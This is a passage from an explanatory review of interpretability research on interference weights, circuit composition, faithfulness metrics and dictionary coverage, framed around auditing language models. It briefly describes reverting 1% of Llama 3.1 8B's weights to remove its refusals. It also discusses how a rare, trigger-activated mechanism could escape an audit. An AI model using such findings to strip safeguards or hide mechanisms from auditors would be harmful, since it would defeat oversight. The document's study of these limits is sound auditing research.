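So training can produce shared computation, but whether it does depends on the penalty. Developers train language models with a penalty that neither experiment tested. Both networks also had a single layer, where the worst noise never appears. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to detect pairs and found dense circuits, whereas most theoretical designs rely on sparse weights.

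### Connections that nobody needs

Interference also affects what researchers see when they try to read a model's circuits from its weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied what they call interference weights, which are connections that exist between features only because the features' directions overlap.

The pentagon from the early toy networks shows how they arise. The network only has to copy each of the five features to its own output, so an ideal circuit would have five connections of strength 1 and none between different features. But neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by 0.31, and the others by −0.81, so when the network's weights are written as connections between features, they include 20 that the task doesn't need.

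The 20 connections remain even if we know all five directions exactly, because the features have to pass through two dimensions to reach the outputs. A better dictionary can only describe those connections more accurately.

Researchers also can't filter out interference by discarding the weak connections, since the interfering connection of −0.81 is nearly as strong as the real ones. Olah and colleagues built a larger toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which real and interfering connections overlapped in strength. They suggest two better ways to distinguish real connections from interference. One is to compare each connection with its strength in an ideal network that has room for every feature. The other is to remove the connection and check whether the model's loss rises.

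Both take a lot of computation because they have to cover every pair of features, and the team worries that it will eventually need billions of features. Measures that take less computation, such as a connection's average effect on ordinary inputs, looked promising in the toy model for keeping the connections that matter most to the loss.

#### "IN" and "utions"

Turner and colleagues then found interference weights in a real but tiny language model, with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "IN" is followed by "E". Yet the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection usually causes no errors because other connections outweigh it.

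The team rewrote the model as about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs. They ranked these connections by how much they changed the model's predictions and removed the lowest 70%. The loss, which was about 3.3 at the end of training, rose by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

This is strong evidence that most of the connections hardly matter on ordinary text, at least in this model. But the result still wasn't a readable circuit diagram. In a random sample, nearly half of the connections helped the model slightly. The team estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit would require about 2.4% of the connections, or 8 million, which is still more than the number of parameters in the model. They suspect that removing interference weights isn't enough, and that the model also needs to be described in terms of different parts.

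Olah and colleagues think people checking a model's goals can probably ignore interference weights, because training didn't select for them. They aren't fully convinced, and suggest that whether anyone can analyse a whole model's circuits may depend on whether these weights can be ignored.

Connections that hardly matter on ordinary text could still add up on text that someone has chosen to make them do so. Pruning these connections makes the model easier to explain, but the explanation could then miss their combined effect in the original model, which is the one people use.

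#### Ranking connections together

Testing connections one at a time can give the wrong answer when some of them cancel one another out. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks all the parts together. At each step of training, the method picks a random number of parts to keep and replaces the rest with their values on a contrasting input. It then adjusts every part's score so that the parts it keeps preserve the model's behaviour. Because the number changes at each step, the resulting single ranking works for both small and large circuits.

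The researchers' test cases include interference weights in toy models. The method should rank the useful connections first and the interfering ones last, because an interfering connection takes up a place without lowering the loss. Toy models suit this test because researchers know which connections the task requires.

They also applied the method to the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to find which changes from training make it refuse harmful requests. Returning 1% of the weights to their earlier values removed most refusals. The model's score on a school maths test fell from 81% to 79.5%, and its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. If every mechanism strongly disturbed every other, such a large change in one behaviour would probably have done more damage elsewhere. However, the tests measure averages, so they would not reveal rare failures.

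### Can developers keep mechanisms apart?

If interference makes explanations hard to combine, developers could try to build models with less of it. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, showed that this can also improve performance. Their network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy on a logic task made up of eight separate conditions. They then spread the same number of nonzero weights over 16 neurons. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept each condition's inputs together, and to 88.7% when they divided the weights at random. Since even a random division helped, much of the original error probably came from conditions interfering with one another in the same neurons. The gains also appeared in small image classifiers, but the team didn't test language models.

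#### Pushing features towards right angles

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried to reduce interference in Gemma 2 2B. They further trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 entries, penalizing overlap between the entries' directions. They then placed it halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through it, and adjusted the rest of the model to work with it.

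The entries' directions became nearly perpendicular only when the researchers penalised overlap. The penalty left the model's accuracy on school maths problems about the same. In one example, the researchers replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a problem about writing letters. The model wrote about Aquaman and still reached the right answer, 624. The researchers repeated this kind of swap with 12 features for first names, and a stronger penalty made it work better.

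They also proved that changing a feature has smaller side effects when the dictionary's directions overlap less. Their bound is an average over features and inputs, so changing a particular feature could have much larger side effects. The experiment produced a new model that is easier to edit, but an auditor can't learn from it how much interference there was in the old one. The training and tests covered only mathematics.

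#### Training with few connections

A more drastic option is to train a model with most of its weights set to zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The team compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted text equally well. For 20 simple coding tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task while every other part stayed at its average value. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

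One circuit closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

These parts aren't completely separate from the rest of the model. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections, and this task uses nine of them. The other 32 are few enough to check by hand, which wouldn't be feasible in an ordinary model.

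Another circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did in both the circuit and the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Understanding the mechanism let the researchers predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs, which an audit needs to do.

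Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary models. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely. Turner and colleagues mention a replication in which small, readable circuits from sparse models sometimes misrepresented what the model was doing.

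For existing models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model alongside the original, with connections at each layer that translate between the two. Their results are preliminary. The auditor would also have to show that the sparse copy works the same way as the original, including on unusual inputs.

### What to measure in a large model

None of these studies measured how strongly the mechanisms of a large, unmodified language model disturb one another. Researchers could measure this using a sample of a few thousand features and the neurons that take them as input.

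For each feature, they would collect ordinary text in which it is absent and add up what everything else in the layer contributes to the neuron that reads the feature. Dividing this sum by the feature's own contribution when it is present gives a real counterpart to the 0.22 in the opening calculation. They would then search for text that makes the ratio as large as possible, which gives a counterpart to the 1.6. They should search only text that a user could type, because most mathematically possible activations never occur in the model.

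The last step is to follow the disturbance through later layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* implies that a model with many circuits sharing weights has to suppress noise from layer to layer. Researchers could add a disturbance of the size they measured and see whether it shrinks, stays the same or grows.

If the ratio were close to 1 on ordinary text, explanations found separately would often fail when combined. If it were small on ordinary text but large on text chosen to raise it, explanations could be combined for everyday use, but a guarantee would need a separate limit on interference. The most hopeful result would be a ratio that stays small even after a long search for such text, though this would not be a proof, since a better search might find text with a higher ratio.

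## Do circuits found one task at a time fit together?

Most published circuits come from studies of a single narrow task. A researcher picks one kind of sentence, looks for the parts of the model that complete it, and explains those parts while holding the rest at typical values. An auditor needs to know what happens when many circuits work on the same text at once. Even if the circuits barely interfered with each other, their explanations might not fit together, because each explanation depends partly on how the researcher looked for the circuit.

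### The circuit that picks the right name

The best-studied circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small finds it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Some attention heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it causes a third group, the name movers, to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

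The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. For one head at a time, they replaced what it sent along a chosen route with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped, that route mattered. After finding the heads that write the answer, they searched the same way for the heads that influence them. The final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. Each matters only at certain positions in the sentence, so the circuit covers 1.1% of the possible combinations of head and position.

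The team then tested the circuit in three ways. Faithfulness asks whether the circuit can do the task while every other head stays at its average output. A model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. In the full model, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong one's on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The circuit alone reached about 3.1, or 87% of that. (The MLPs kept running throughout, so this circuit explains only the attention heads.)

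A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, a circuit with one copy is faithful but incomplete. To detect this, researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and check that both get worse by the same amount. The circuit passed when the team removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the worst heads to remove, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the whole original preference. The third test is minimality, which means that every head in the circuit is needed. The circuit passed, since each head made a difference of at least 1% in some setting.

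The explanation that the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name also predicted that it would make mistakes when both names were repeated. When the team added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again instead didn't cause this problem. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do in the altered sentences. Later work, reviewed in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), found that the model reuses the circuit on variants of the prompt, but with extra connections from the input.

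### The same heads in a different task

If every task had its own circuit, explaining a model would take as many explanations as there are tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for shared parts in GPT-2 medium. They first found the name circuit again in this larger model, then studied a task in which the model is given a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the colour of the pencil.

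The name circuit had 29 heads and the colour circuit had 28, and they shared 25. That is 78% of the 32 distinct heads in the two circuits combined. Sets of these sizes chosen at random from the model's 384 heads would share about two.

GPT-2 medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. The heads that steer attention away from the wrong name were also active on this task, but they affected all the colours and so didn't help. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to attend to the wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

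The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. Better evidence is that the later heads, which copy the answer, attended less to the wrong colours, as the explanation of the name circuit predicts. An explanation learned from one task therefore correctly predicted the effect of a change in another.

Not all circuits overlap like this. Merullo and colleagues found essentially no overlap between the name circuit in GPT-2 small and the published circuit for "greater than", which completes a range of years with a later year.

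Overlap can also be misleading. In the five models that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined, circuits built from whole heads and MLP layers shared most of their parts, but removing one task's circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as on its own task. The shared parts were largely the same MLP layers. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so MLP layers can't have inflated their 78% overlap. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to their task, but they varied so much from one example to the next that no single circuit described the task well.

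### Joining two circuits

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) directly tested whether circuits combine. They trained a model with 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols in ten ways. For example, "reverse" turns A B C D into D C B A, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "echo" repeats the last one. For each operation, they trained a mask that kept as few of the model's internal activations as possible and replaced the others with their averages, while leaving the output nearly unchanged.

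Most pairs of circuits shared 20–30% of the activations that either one kept. The figure was 36–42% for reverse, swap and "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end. The largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 24% by chance. Smaller circuits would overlap less.

The researchers then joined pairs of circuits by keeping everything that was in either one.

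| Circuits joined | Task tested | First alone | Second alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | fails | fails | 78% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

The first result is encouraging, because two circuits together did a task that neither could do alone. The last is worrying for anyone merging explanations, because the joined circuit contained every part of the reverse circuit but reversed strings correctly less than half as often. This could not happen in a decomposition that met Bushnaq and colleagues' union condition. The test itself may have caused part of the drop, because the discarded activations had to be set to averages from one of the two tasks. Vigouroux and Sharkey's later joint run on two Python prompts went more smoothly, but it didn't test what a joined circuit could do.

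### Parts that stand in for one another

Joining circuits also requires knowing what each part contributes, and researchers usually learn this by removing that part. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little of this copying took over. The team guessed that this happened because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

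In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can compensate for removed layers even if it wasn't trained with dropout. They removed attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without it. On prompts about facts, the later layers made up for roughly 70% of the lost score when the removed layer was in the middle of the network. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less.

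Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same self-repair with single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model makes up for the other 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Possibly 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the output. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so this step amplifies everything that remains.

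Because of self-repair, the effects of removing parts one at a time don't sum to the effect of removing them together. Suppose two heads back each other up, and removing either one alone lowers the right answer's logit by 0.2. Adding the two results predicts that removing both would lower it by 0.4, but the true drop could be 3.

Layers also counteract one another in an intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to write partly the opposite of what the previous layer wrote. The average similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, which means that the second cancels about a fifth of the first if the two are equally large. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match.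 A circuit diagram that records what a head writes may therefore include content that the next layer partly erases. This pattern can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2, because GPT-2 doesn't show it.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

The name circuit's score of 87% comes from one way of ablating, or switching off, the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with other reasonable choices. It cut individual connections instead of whole heads, used activations from another sentence instead of averages, or ablated at every position in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name higher.

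Even the order of the arithmetic affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives about 540%. The circuit is wrong about both sentences, but its errors nearly cancel in the first calculation. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit matched the model well on average but was far off on many individual prompts.

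*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) treats a circuit that is faithful on a family of prompts as faithful on each prompt in that family. This inference is valid if the circuit has to pass the test on every prompt, but not if its score is averaged over the prompts.

Methods for finding circuits differ partly because they address different questions. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences preserves whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next. Setting the output to zero removes that information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that work out that a name is needed. Neither method is wrong, but joining a circuit found with one to a circuit found with the other combines answers to different questions.

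### Several circuits for one behaviour

A researcher who uses one method consistently may still find more than one circuit that passes its test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check a very large number of possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They found 85 different circuits in it that did this perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, 536 possible interpretations as a series of logical steps.

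Interpretations of the same network can contradict one another. Suppose a network detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It might check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. Or it might check for the first without the second, check for the second without the first, and accept either. Both descriptions give the right answer for all four input combinations, but the neurons in the middle represent different things in each.

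Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants good predictions. It matters more when circuits have to be combined. If another circuit changes one of the middle neurons, the two descriptions can predict different outcomes, and tests on the original task couldn't have shown which was right.

Méloux and colleagues found that the number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network but fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, at least up to four. A language model does many tasks with the same weights, which may rule out more of the alternative explanations. But the researchers didn't test language models, and they warn that results from such tiny networks may not carry over.

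### One task, several mechanisms

The model may not process every version of the name task in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports separate searches for circuits on variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, or sentences with three people instead of two. A circuit found on one variant was faithful on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. For some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant.

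In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for every prompt. For each important attention head, they looked for the signals from earlier parts of the model that made the head attend to a particular word. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or the second name in the sentence. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the original circuit scored higher on one order of names than on the other. In Pythia-160M, another small model, the groups depended on the wording instead.

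One of the name movers that Wang and colleagues identified appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals in each. The head responds to a signal that an AI labeled "second item in a parallel pair" when the right name comes second, and to more general cues about sentence structure when the right name comes first. Someone comparing lists of heads would conclude that the model does the same thing in both cases.

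Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern when they translated the task. A multilingual model used many of the same parts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between those parts were specific to one language. So even when two tasks share most of their heads, as the name and colour tasks do, an explanation of one may be partly wrong about the other. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B, had a description that passed the researchers' test.

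### Graphs of a single prompt

The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues also describe one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their replacement model, which has transcoders instead of MLPs, gave the same next token as the original only about half the time before they corrected it for the prompt. The corrections, called error terms, can influence the answer, but the graph doesn't show what produced them. They also froze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values for that prompt, so each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features and error terms, which the graph can show exactly.

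Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One success was a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph ran from Dallas through features for Texas to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The California features found with one prompt therefore worked as expected in another, though the two prompts had nearly the same form.

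Merging whole graphs is harder because the frozen values differ between prompts. Suppose one feature affects another through an attention head, and the strength of the connection is 2 times the head's attention weight on the relevant word. If that weight is 0.9 in one prompt and 0.1 in the next, the connection is 1.8 in the first graph and 0.2 in the second. Neither graph explains the difference, because both treat the attention pattern as fixed. The error terms are also specific to each prompt.

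Researchers could instead look for weights that are the same on every prompt. Connections that bypass attention have such weights, but many of the strong ones are interference weights. Ameisen and colleagues reduced this interference by emphasizing connections between features that are often active together. The result depends on the text used to measure how often that happens, and it understates connections that matter only on rare text.

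Franco and colleagues' method fills one of these gaps by explaining why heads attend where they do, but it doesn't trace what caused the MLPs' outputs, which attribution graphs were built to show. They also group circuits, which is a step towards merging them because it reveals which prompts an explanation might cover. However, they summarise each group with the circuit most similar to the others and don't build a single circuit that works for all the group's prompts.

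### Testing two circuits on the same sentence

Predicting what a model does when it needs two skills at once, the test suggested earlier for a choice of parts, would also work for circuits. GPT-2 small would be a good first model to test, because Franco and colleagues have traced circuits in it for the name task and for choosing a pronoun of the right gender. Both circuits could affect the word that follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", since either "Mary" or "her" would make sense there.

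The researchers would find the two circuits separately, using the same ablation method, and write down predictions for the combined sentence. The pronoun circuit alone may not favor "her" much over "him", because the sentence names a woman and a man. If the heads that steer attention away from "John" also feed the pronoun circuit, the model should favor "her"; otherwise, it should give the two pronouns similar probabilities. The researchers should be able to predict which result they will get from the two circuit diagrams alone.

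The predictions should also cover new versions of the sentence. Repeating "Mary" should weaken the model's preference for that name, and the researchers would have to say whether "her" will become less likely too. They would also predict what happens when they replace the output of a head that appears in both circuits with that head's output from another sentence. For comparison, someone who knew only how the model behaves on each task separately would make predictions for the same sentences. If that person did just as well, knowing the circuits would not have improved the predictions. The researchers should report the result for every sentence, because an average could hide large errors in opposite directions.

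One successful test on a pair of circuits would be little evidence about a large model, so researchers would need to repeat the test on randomly chosen pairs. If 300 such pairs all passed, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of pairs fail. But 1,000 circuits form about 500,000 pairs, so nearly 5,000 pairs might still behave in ways that they couldn't predict from the separate explanations.

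## How much of the model do the explanations leave out?

An audit that finds nothing dangerous among a model's explained mechanisms could still miss a dangerous one in the rest of the model, so a claim that the model has none can be no stronger than the coverage of the search. Researchers measure coverage in several ways, and the same dictionary can look nearly complete on one measure and badly incomplete on another.

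### Does a dictionary that fits the activations contain the features?

The simplest measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in a layer's activations that a dictionary reproduces. According to Shi and colleagues, each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested this measure on artificial activations built from known features. The researchers mixed 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. They trained dictionaries with 3,200 entries, which explained 71% of the variance. But three of the four dictionary designs found only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common, and the best design found 43%. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, so these percentages may not apply to language models.

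Variance is also a poor guide to what affects a model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that isolated the part of a concept's representation most closely tied to the words the model might produce. This part typically made up 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for the same part of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in only 5%. In principle, then, a dictionary could explain 93% of the variance and miss the part that most affects the model's answers. Conversely, an ordinary dictionary in another study had 593 entries for a direction that had almost no effect on the model's output.

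### Why 97% can mean 12%

A second measure, loss recovered, looks at the model's predictions instead. It is the kind of figure Bricken and colleagues gave when they reported recovering 79% of a layer's contribution. The usual version compares the loss with the dictionary standing in for a layer to the loss with the layer's activations set to zero:

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with dictionary) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

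Researchers still use this formula, for example in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). But zeroing a layer in the middle of a model nearly destroys it, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison. Suppose the loss is 2 originally, 3 with the dictionary and 13 with zeros. The dictionary has recovered 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, but a much weaker model with a loss of 3 would get the same score.

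In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq proposed judging a sparse autoencoder by inserting it into a model and asking how much computing power it would take to train a model with the resulting loss. Early in training, a model improves quickly by learning common patterns, while later improvements are smaller and take more computing power. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Extrapolating roughly from published scaling curves, he estimated in 2024 that inserting a single sparse autoencoder usually degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Others in the discussion agreed that loss recovered is a misleading measure, but noted that the right curve is hard to find and that a dictionary can be useful even if it fails this test.

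In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues could avoid the extrapolation because they had trained their 67-million-parameter model themselves. For each version of their decomposition, they looked up the point in training when the model first reached the same loss. The table also gives the loss recovered, calculated with uniform guessing (a loss of about 10.8) as the baseline instead of zeroed activations.

| What the researchers ran | Loss | Loss recovered | Training compute recovered |
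|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Random removals of unimportant pieces | 2.84 | 98.4% | 27% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 12% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8% |

The last two rows matter most for an explanation, because a person would study only the pieces that count as important. The figures in those rows are about as good as the 10% for the GPT-4 autoencoder. That autoencoder replaced just one layer, while this decomposition covers every attention and MLP layer. The models are very different, though, and Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no other method with a published figure of this kind.

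Small percentages elsewhere deserve the same suspicion. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest neuron activations, their model's loss rose by 2.9%. The same rise in the small model above would take its loss from 2.71 to 2.79, between the rows for 82% and 27%. Their model could be more or less sensitive than the small one.

Small errors spread across all the mechanisms could raise the loss enough to give a score of 12%, so that score doesn't mean 88% of the mechanisms are missing. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out missing mechanisms. If a mechanism affects one token in a billion, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 10, the average loss rises by 0.00000001, which is too small to notice in any of the figures above.

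### The dark matter

Researchers call the part of a model's activations that a dictionary fails to reproduce "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines this error in three open models with two to nine billion parameters. A linear formula that predicted the error from the original activations accounted for 15–72% of its variation, depending on the dictionary, and about half in a typical case. A similar formula for the size of the error accounted for 70–95%.

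The errors are therefore far from random. The predictable part, which shrinks as dictionaries grow, suggests that there are whole groups of directions the dictionary mostly fails to reproduce. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size even with dictionaries many times larger. It also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features, since a second dictionary trained on it fitted worse and had entries that were harder to describe. But it raised the model's loss about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

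Shi and colleagues fitted a curve for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. On that curve, a dictionary with d entries leaves a share of 0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317) of the variance unexplained, or about 31% for 16,000 entries, 22% for a million and 19% for a billion. The last figure is extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested, and a different kind of dictionary might do better. But if the curve holds, making these dictionaries bigger will never get the unexplained share below 18.6%.

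Engels and colleagues also found that large dictionaries do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. An auditor who checks a model with both a small and a large dictionary therefore gains less than if the two dictionaries' errors were independent.

### Errors at every layer

Most of these figures come from replacing one layer, but a circuit spans many. The error terms in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues show how the gaps add up across layers. Shi and colleagues compare two sets of graphs for an 18-layer model, one built with a separate transcoder for each layer and the other with transcoders whose entries can write to several layers.

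| | Separate transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence that comes from features, not errors | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of steps from input to output | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Influence along paths that avoid every error term | 37% | 61% |

Multiplying the share of influence that remains after each step nearly reproduces the bottom row. If 78% remains after each step, 0.78^3.7, or about 40%, remains after 3.7 steps. For the cross-layer transcoders, 0.80^2.3 is about 60%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from shorter paths, since each step is hardly better explained. At 80% per step, a mechanism with ten steps would have about 11% of its influence on fully explained paths.

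The readable circuits depend on what the explanations leave out. Shi and colleagues report that when researchers built circuits from dictionary entries and then removed the errors in the residual stream, the part the dictionary fails to capture, the model's performance collapsed.

### Good scores for networks that have learned nothing

Some researchers judge a dictionary by how well its entries can be described. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this measure in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes. Some of the models were ordinary, and others had random weights, so they had learned nothing. A language model described a sample of entries, then used each description to pick out the tokens that activated the entry. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the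 scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower.

A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector every time, so a dictionary can learn an entry for that token. When Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. The entries in the random networks mostly described the text, and many responded to only one or a few different tokens. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

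The experiment shows that an auditor can't treat the share of a dictionary's entries that have good descriptions as the share of the model's computation that the dictionary has captured, though dictionaries for trained models may still be meaningful.

The frozen dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* support the same conclusion, but the ones that nearly matched ordinary dictionaries at editing what a model knows were not fully frozen. Their directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. Fully frozen directions scored about 0.6 on that test, compared with about 0.7 for nearly frozen ones. They also explained 58% of the variance, compared with 79% for nearly frozen directions and 85% for ordinary ones.

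A "nearly frozen" dictionary can still learn a good deal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction has a similarity of almost 0 to any given feature, but turning it by 37 degrees can raise that to 0.6. The near-tie is therefore strong evidence against the tests, but weaker evidence that ordinary training finds nothing. Shi and colleagues report a clearer difference in a harder test on GPT-2 small's circuit for picking the right name, where dictionaries with frozen directions gave researchers much less control than trained ones.

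### Once in a billion tokens

All these measures are averages over some collection of text, and a feature that is never active in that text can't appear on a list made from it. Suppose a dangerous mechanism is active at random on one token in a billion. The table shows how often a search should be expected to find it.

| Tokens searched | Expected activations | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.1 | 90% |
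| 500 million | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 0.005% |

Heap and colleagues trained their main dictionaries on 100 million tokens, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 500 million. Most dictionaries trained on samples of these sizes would never encounter the mechanism. Tigges and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for strong neuron activations, and a sample that large would almost certainly include it.

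Ten activations may still not be enough, because using an entry on ten tokens out of 10 billion does little to improve a dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also excluded from its description test any entry active on fewer than one token in a million, and Bushnaq and colleagues used a similar threshold to decide which of their pieces were in use. This mechanism is a thousand times too rare to meet either threshold. Its ten activations could top a neuron's list of examples if it has that neuron to itself, but they could be lost among millions of others if it shares the neuron with something common.

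*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised dictionaries for rare concepts. These could help an auditor who already suspects a problem in a particular subject, but a full list of concepts was meant to help auditors find problems that nobody suspected.

Finding no sign of a mechanism in a large search sets only a loose limit on how often it is active. If it never appears in 10 billion tokens, auditors can be 95% confident that it is active on fewer than about three tokens in 10 billion. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day could still activate it about 300 times a day. The limit also assumes that users write the same kind of text as the sample, but someone who knows a secret trigger phrase can activate the mechanism at will.

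### Descriptions that change with the text

A search can also cover a feature but describe it wrongly. Shi and colleagues recount a study in which people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual numbers in BERT's final layer. For one number, three collections of text led to three confident descriptions that contradicted one another. People found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences for individual numbers, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that activate the same direction tend to resemble each other, whether or not the model uses that direction.

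Checking a description on another collection can expose this mistake. But auditors care most about inputs unlike any in their collections, such as attempts to get around safeguards. For these, testingthewaters suggests checking whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does. An explanation that fails this test adds nothing to an audit, even if it fits ordinary text well.

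### Can auditors cover the weights instead?

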